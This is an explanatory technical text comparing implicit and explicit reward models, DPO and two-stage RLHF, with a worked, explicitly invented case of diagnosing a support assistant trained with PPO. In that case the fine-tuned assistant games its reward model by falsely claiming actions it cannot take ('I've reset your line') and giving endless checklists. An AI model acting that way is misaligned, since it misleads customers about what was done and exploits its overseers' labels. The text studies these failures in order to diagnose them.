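In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared explicit and implicit reward models. In one experiment, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds of model ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones scored about 2%, far below chance. Making one phrasing of agreement more likely had apparently lowered the relative reward of other phrasings.

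With ordinary chat data, the implicit models were also less accurate on paraphrased and translated responses, but they did as well or better when the topic changed to math or code. Across five shifted datasets, Lin and colleagues found that the implicit models were less accurate by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most, so the near-total failure on paraphrases is an extreme case.

Another experiment shows that an accurate implicit reward is weak evidence of what the policy will write. Models learned to recognize routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The implicit reward model picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, but the same model produced no valid routes when used as a policy.

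The company uses the explicit reward model to score the DPO model's bad answers and some good ones. If it ranks the good ones higher, the comparisons contained enough information, and DPO failed to use it. If it ranks the bad ones higher, the labels may be at fault, or the explicit model may have learned a wrong feature. The company can run the earlier tests on the explicit model.

### Where DPO and two-stage training differ in theory

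DPO and two-stage training, meaning a reward model followed by reinforcement learning, have the same ideal solution if the policy can represent every possible distribution over responses. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show what happens when it can't. DPO then finds the expressible implicit reward that fits the labels best, with each kind of pair counting as often as it appears:

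$$\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{y,\,y'} n_{y,y'}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*_{y,y'} \,\|\, p^{\,r}_{y,y'}\big)$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is the set of implicit rewards the policy can express, $n$ is the number of comparisons between two responses, and $p^*$ and $p^{\,r}$ are the true and predicted probabilities that the first response is preferred.

In their example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy starts out uniform and has one parameter, which can only raise A while lowering B or the reverse. Here are the results with $\beta = 5$ and unlimited, correctly generated labels:

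| Training | A (reward 1) | B (reward 2) | C (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between A and C | 40.2% | 26.9% | 32.9% | 0.94 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between A and B | 30.1% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 1.03 |
| Two-stage, correct reward model | 29.7% | 37.1% | 33.2% | 1.04 |

In the second row, DPO raises the probability of A to match its advantage over C, and B becomes less likely as a result. In the logs, the best response becomes less likely while a worse one becomes more likely, whereas in displacement both become less likely. More data with the same mix of pairs wouldn't help. Gopalan and colleagues propose adding auxiliary variables to the loss. This beat DPO on several language models, but they compared it only with other direct methods, so the improvement doesn't establish that this kind of misspecification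 had been limiting DPO's performance.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out which method does better with unlimited data and perfect optimization:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Both methods are optimal | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy can't** | Two-stage training is at least as good | Either can win |

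In the lower left cell, DPO doesn't always match two-stage training, even with fresh pairs. In the lower right cell, the two methods perform equally well if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, and DPO with fresh pairs can outperform both. Shi and colleagues checked these predictions on a 774-million-parameter model. Two-stage training did better when they froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO with fresh pairs did better when they weakened the reward model.

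Two-stage training can have another advantage when data is limited. A reward model only has to score finished responses, but a DPO policy has to learn how each word affects the rewards still obtainable. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the true reward depends on $k$ of $d$ features, and the reward model's error shrinks like $k \log d / n$ while DPO's shrinks like $d/n$. For $k = 50$ and $d = 1{,}000$, that is about a threefold difference, ignoring constants. The faster rate requires an estimator designed to find the few relevant features, which ordinary reward-model training doesn't use. In their experiments, ordinary reward models still learned better than DPO from 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, especially with fewer comparisons.

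### When DPO fails and two-stage training doesn't

If both methods used the same comparisons and ended at similar KL divergences, bad labels alone can't explain why only DPO failed. Two-stage training differs from DPO both in using an explicit reward model and in training on fresh responses. To separate these effects, the company can have the reward model label fresh pairs of responses from the policy, then run DPO on those pairs. If DPO then performs as well as two-stage training, the fixed dataset was probably the problem, either because it lacked important responses or because it had too few comparisons for DPO. Repeating ordinary DPO with more pairs of the original kind can distinguish these two explanations.

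If fresh pairs don't close the gap, the policy may be unable to express the reward. Training more of its layers, or using a larger model, should then help DPO more than it helps two-stage training. The company can also change which kinds of responses it compares while keeping the number of pairs fixed. A large change in the policy would fit Gopalan and colleagues' account, although new pairs can also change the result by covering responses the old ones missed.

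## A worked diagnosis with several possible causes

Each cause of a bad fine-tuned model should produce its own pattern of test results, but many individual results fit several causes. In this table, an asterisk marks an expected result shared by at least one other cause in the same column.

| Cause | Proxy reward and independent score during training | Failures as comparisons are added | Reward model's agreement with the usual labelers | Pairs that differ in one feature | Experts' verdicts on the labelers' pairs | Control run with a trusted reward |
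|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient data | Proxy up, other down* | Become rarer | Low on old and current answers | Reward model's errors change with the training sample | Match the labelers'* | Succeeds* |
| Distribution shift | Proxy up, other down* | Stay common* | High on old answers, low on current ones* | Reward model overrates only extreme versions | Match the labelers'* | Succeeds* |
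| Reward model learned the wrong feature | Proxy up, other down* | Stay common* | High on old answers, low on current ones* | Reward model overrates ordinary versions too | Match the labelers'* | Succeeds* |
| Labelers reward something other than the goal | Proxy up, other down* | Stay common* | High on both* | Reward model matches the labelers* | Differ | Succeeds* |
| Faulty optimization | Proxy flat or down* | Stay common* | High on both* | Reward model matches the labelers* | Match the labelers'* | Stalls, though best-of-$n$ succeeds |
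| Inability | Proxy flat or down* | Stay common* | High on both* | Reward model matches the labelers* | Match the labelers'* | Stalls, and best-of-$n$ fails too |
| Misgeneralization | Both up on training prompts | Stay common* | High on both* | Reward model matches the labelers* | Match the labelers'* | Succeeds on training prompts, fails on some new ones |

Only the cells without an asterisk can single out a cause. For example, a proxy reward that rises while an independent score falls has four possible causes. These predictions are tendencies, and they assume only one cause is present. If there are two, a company has to work out which cause produced which failures.

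### A support assistant that doesn't solve problems

This case and its numbers are invented. An internet provider uses PPO to train an assistant that answers support requests. The reward model was trained on 20,000 comparisons in which contract labelers judged pairs of answers from the reference policy. The proxy reward rises throughout training, but customers keep calling back about the same problems.

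The company has 1,000 past requests with known solutions. Technicians check whether each policy's answers would solve them, without knowing which policy produced which answer.

| | Reference policy | Fine-tuned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 620 | 510 |
| Claims an action the assistant can't take ("I've reset your line") | 3 | 170 |
| Gives 20 or more steps but leaves out the one that matters | 2 | 110 |
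| Fails in another way | 375 | 210 |

The drop of 11 percentage points in solved problems is about five times its standard error, so training almost certainly caused it. The model solved more problems before training, so inability can't explain the drop. The saved answers score higher when the company runs the reward model outside the training code, which makes faulty optimization a less likely cause. Training reduced the other failures, but it added more false claims and endless checklists than it removed.

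Next, the company retrains the reward model on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 comparisons, and uses each version to pick the best of 64 answers from the reference policy. The chosen answer has one of the two new faults 14%, 15% and 14% of the time, respectively. This makes a general shortage of data a less likely cause, although the dataset may still have too few examples of these two faults.

The usual labelers then judge 1,250 old pairs and 1,250 current ones. Each current pair has one answer from the fine-tuned policy and one from the reference policy. The reward model agrees with a labeler on 71% of the old pairs and 63% of the current ones. Two labelers agree with each other 73% of the time on both sets, so the current pairs aren't harder to judge. After correction for the labelers' random errors, the reward model picks the majority's choice on 81% of the old pairs and 69% of the current ones.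 Either distribution shift or a wrong feature would produce this drop.

To tell these two apart, the company edits one feature in each of several hundred ordinary answers and records how often each judge prefers the edited version to the original.

| Edit | Reward model | Usual labelers | Technicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist grows from 4 steps to 7 | 56% | 54% | 50% |
| Checklist grows from 4 steps to 20 | 70% | 31% | 22% |
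| Answer adds a false claim to have reset the line | 66% | 64% | 6% |

The reward model scores checklists much as the labelers do at lengths common in its training data and goes wrong only far outside that range, which suggests distribution shift. The false claims have a different cause, because the labelers rate them nearly as highly as the reward model does. The labelers can't see whether anyone reset the line, and the answer sounds helpful.

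Technicians also judge the current pairs. They prefer the fine-tuned policy's answer 41% of the time, compared with 55% for the labelers and 70% for the reward model. Two technicians agree 85% of the time, but a technician and a labeler agree only 58%. The ratio that corrects for random errors is 0.28, but it would be 1 if carelessness alone explained the disagreement.

Finally, the company runs PPO with a trusted reward on a separate set of requests with known solutions. The resulting policy solves 74% of the test requests and does no worse on new topics. This weakens the case for misgeneralization and further weakens the case for faulty optimization. The remaining possible causes are distribution shift and the labelers' preferences, and both seem to be present.

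### Crossing amount, source and labelers

The company still doesn't know how much each cause matters or whether fixing one would be enough. To find out, it builds eight datasets, one for each combination of three factors: 4,000 or 8,000 comparisons, old or current pairs, and the usual labelers or technicians. Each smaller dataset is a random half of the matching larger one. The support requests, instructions, time per pair, starting model and number of training steps stay the same. The company trains three reward models on each dataset, with different random seeds.

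All the reward models are tested on how well they match the majority verdict of three technicians on the same 1,250 new current pairs. Testing each model on the kind of data it was trained on would be misleading. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), reward models trained on other models' responses improved on held-out data from the same source, but didn't improve the policies trained with them.

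| Comparisons | Old pairs, usual labelers | Old pairs, technicians | Current pairs, usual labelers | Current pairs, technicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 54% | 56% | 60% | 70% |
| 8,000 | 55% | 57% | 61% | 75% |

A main effect is the change from switching one factor, averaged over all settings of the others. Here it is 11 points for switching from old to current pairs, 7 for switching to technicians, and 2 for doubling the data.

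The two factors interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. Technicians add only 2 points on old pairs but 10 to 14 on current ones, so the average of 7 is misleading for both. They add little on the old pairs because only about 50 of the 8,000 contain a false claim for them to correct. The current pairs contain plenty of false claims, which the usual labelers see but approve of. Even a perfect copy of the usual labelers would match the technicians' majority on only about 64% of the test pairs.

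Training on a reward model that agrees with technicians may still produce a bad policy, so the company also trains a separate policy with the reward model from each of the four larger datasets, stopping each run at the same KL divergence.

| Training data | Solved | False claims | Endless checklists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pairs, usual labelers | 50% | 17% | 12% |
| Old pairs, technicians | 52% | 15% | 11% |
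| Current pairs, usual labelers | 58% | 18% | 3% |
| Current pairs, technicians | 73% | 3% | 3% |

Endless checklists become rare whenever the reward model is trained on current answers, regardless of who labeled them, so distribution shift caused the checklists. False claims become rare only when technicians label the current answers. If the company had changed one factor at a time, it would have seen gains of 2 and 8 points and might have expected about 10 from changing both, but the actual gain is 23.

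### How many pairs the comparison needs

With technicians judging current pairs, doubling the data raised agreement from 70% to 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(0.75\times 0.25 + 0.70\times 0.30\big)}{(0.75-0.70)^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

independent pairs. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, provides free software for this calculation.

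The company needs fewer pairs if two reward models judge the same ones, because pairs that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the comparison. If exactly one model is right on a share $d$ of the pairs and the gap is $\delta$, the company needs about $7.84\,(d-\delta^2)/\delta^2$ pairs. With $d = 25\%$ and a gap of 5 points, that is about 780. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired approach whenever two models answer the same questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test to any number of models, so the company can use it to compare eight reward models at once.

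Pairs about the same support request aren't independent. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive standard error. If the company takes four pairs from each request and their results have a correlation of 0.3, it needs $1 + 3 \times 0.3 = 1.9$ times as many pairs, or about 2,400 per group instead of 1,250.

Detecting an interaction takes more data than detecting a main effect. In a two-by-two design with separate test pairs for each cell, a total of 2,500 pairs is enough to detect a 5-point main effect, because each average uses half of them. Detecting a 5-point interaction, which is a difference between two effects, takes about 10,000 pairs. In the support case, doubling the data added 5 points for technicians' labels on current pairs but only 1 point elsewhere. With separate test pairs, the standard error of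 that 4-point difference would be about 2.7 points, so it could easily be chance. The 10-point interaction between source and labelers is much less likely to be chance.

The company should choose these few comparisons in advance, because eight reward models allow 28 pairwise comparisons, and one or two will probably look significant even if all eight models are equally good. Chandrahas reanalyzed a published ranking of nine models on 14,042 questions and corrected for all 36 comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were no longer significant.

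### What published experiments of this kind found

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, changed one component at a time in about 240 training runs with shared code and data. On grade-school math problems, model size made a difference of about 50 points, the type of training about 10, generating responses during training, rather than using fixed pairs, about 9, and the choice of DPO loss function about 1. None of the 19 alternative losses significantly beat the original.

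These effects would be larger if the options compared had differed more. The smallest model scored 19.6% and the largest 75.8% even before this training, so most of the "50 points" was already there. The figure for loss functions leaves out a variant called SimPO, which scored 11.5 points below DPO at one model size. The effects also depended on the test. Five methods that spanned 19.3 points on the grade-school problems were within 0.54 points of one another on competition problems.

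Li's study also shows how a missing experimental condition can leave a cause uncertain. SimPO did worst among the main preference methods at small sizes and best at 7 billion parameters. But Li trained the largest models with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, and trained all the weights in the main runs at smaller sizes. Li compared LoRA with full training at 3 billion parameters, found little difference, and concluded that size caused the reversal. That is plausible, but without a full-training run at 7 billion, the study can't rule out that LoRA affects the results only in larger models.

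More test questions don't reduce the variation between training runs. Li found that a software bug had caused the random seeds to be ignored, so runs that should have differed were identical. After the fix, DPO's accuracy at 3 billion parameters had a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds. The standard deviations reported at 7 billion are still zero, so those results apparently predate the fix, and SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO there could be due to chance. The provider in the support case should check that its three seeds produce three different reward models.

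*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi et al., 2025) compared 17 algorithms in over 3,500 runs, using the same starting models and reward models throughout. DPO and several simple reinforcement learning methods did better than PPO. According to the paper, earlier studies from the Tulu project found that PPO did slightly better than DPO, and that larger reward models and synthetic data annotated for helpfulness improved results. Spangher and colleagues' version of DPO collects new preferences during training, so the source of the responses may explain part of the disagreement over PPO and DPO.

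Their test was also small. With 200 prompts, it could reliably distinguish a win rate of about 60% from 50%. They estimate that their AI judge was right 70% of the time. If its errors are random, a true win rate of 75% shows up as only 60%, so the test would often miss smaller advantages.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found an interaction involving the source of responses. They trained models with DPO on either a fixed set of responses or each model's own responses, using the same prompts and AI labeler for both. The table shows the change in length-adjusted win rate.

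| Starting model | Fixed responses | Model's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +3.1 points | +9.5 points |
| Zephyr after supervised training | +12.7 points | +5.6 points |
| Zephyr after a round on fixed responses | +3.0 points | +12.5 points |

On average, a model's own responses did about 3 points better, but the better choice for Zephyr reversed between rounds. Sun and colleagues suggest that models need diverse responses at first and high-quality ones later.

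Response quality could also explain the reversal, because a weak model's own responses are often worse than the fixed ones. *InCo-DPO* (2025) also found that a base model did better when trained on a much stronger model's responses than on its own, while two instruction-tuned models did better with their own. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) varied quality directly and found that better preferred responses consistently improved DPO, while the quality of the rejected ones made little difference.

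*CroCo* (2026) attributes the benefit to which model wrote the responses. A 9-billion-parameter model gained at most 1.7 points from a 3-billion-parameter model's responses, even though the smaller model learned well from its own. But the smaller model's responses may also have been worse than those the larger one could write.

Response quality seems to matter less when the comparisons train a separate reward model, as in the support case. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), policies had a win rate of 26.8% when their reward model was trained on the starting policy's own responses, and 22.4% when it was trained on responses from a much stronger model. A reward model has to rank the responses that the policy writes, not imitate the preferred one.

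*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) kept the algorithm fixed and found that training on a model's own responses helped mostly on tasks with objectively correct answers, such as math. The provider might therefore see a larger benefit on technical faults than on the tone of its answers.

### Why a successful remedy doesn't identify the cause

Suppose the provider had skipped the tests and doubled the KL coefficient $\beta$. In the exact solution of the training objective, doubling $\beta$ replaces the factor by which training raised the odds of each kind of answer with its square root. False claims would fall from 17% of answers to about 3%, and endless checklists from 11% to about 2%. Both failures would nearly disappear, although they have different causes and the reward model would be as wrong as before. Stopping training earlier would work in much the same way. Either remedy would also lose some of the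 improvement on other requests.

A remedy can also succeed because it changes several things at once. If technicians label a new batch of the assistant's current answers, the company gets new responses, better labels and more data. If the assistant then improves, the company won't know which of these changes was necessary.

A remedy that reduces over-optimization does not by itself identify the cause, because several different remedies work. Gao and colleagues reduced over-optimization with more data, Coste and colleagues with ensembles, and Wolf and colleagues with fresh labels. Wolf and colleagues also got higher gold scores from larger reward models.

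The measure of success can also mislead. When *Chasing the Tail* combined both kinds of responses, the policy's win rate rose from 26.8% to 30.7%, but its score on a separate medical benchmark stayed at 0.303. The same AI model had labeled the comparisons and judged the wins, so the policy may just have learned more of that model's preferences. The combined dataset may also have been larger, which would make it unclear whether the gain came from having more data or from combining the two kinds of responses.

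The company learns more from a remedy if it first writes down which failures the remedy should change. If distribution shift causes the checklists and the labelers cause the false claims, fresh labels from the usual labelers should remove the checklists but leave the false claims. A stronger KL penalty should reduce both. An overall rise in solved problems would fit either explanation.

### What to run first when labels are expensive

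The crossed experiment reuses 8,000 existing labels but needs 24,000 new ones, two thirds of them from technicians. If a judgment costs \$1 from a usual labeler and \$10 from a technician, the new labels and the test set together cost about \$205,000.

The company should start with tests that need no new preference labels. It can rescore saved answers outside the training code, compare both policies on requests with known solutions, and retrain the reward model on parts of the existing data. If enough solutions are known, it can also run the control with a trusted reward. A technician should read about 50 failed answers at this stage, because later tests depend on knowing which kinds of failure to look for.

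The best first purchase is a set of 300 current pairs, each judged by one usual labeler and one technician, for \$3,300. These judgments show whether the reward model overrates the new answers compared with the labelers, and whether the labelers overrate them compared with the technicians. In the support case, those gaps were 15 and 14 points, large enough to detect with about 200 pairs. Having a second labeler and a second technician judge the same pairs costs another \$3,300 and shows how much of the disagreement is random.

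The next step is to test pairs that differ in only one feature. Having both groups judge 100 pairs costs \$1,100 for each suspected fault. This test would have exposed both problems in the support case, where the judges' preferences differed by at least 39 points.

The crossed experiment is worth paying for only if two causes remain and their remedies differ a lot in cost. Varying the amount of data adds no labeling cost, because each smaller dataset is half of a larger one. Leaving out technicians' labels on old pairs saves \$80,000, but then the company can't measure the interaction. If the company only wants a working assistant, it can spend \$80,000 on technicians' labels for 8,000 current pairs and skip the rest, but it won't learn whether \$8,000 of ordinary labels would have been enough.
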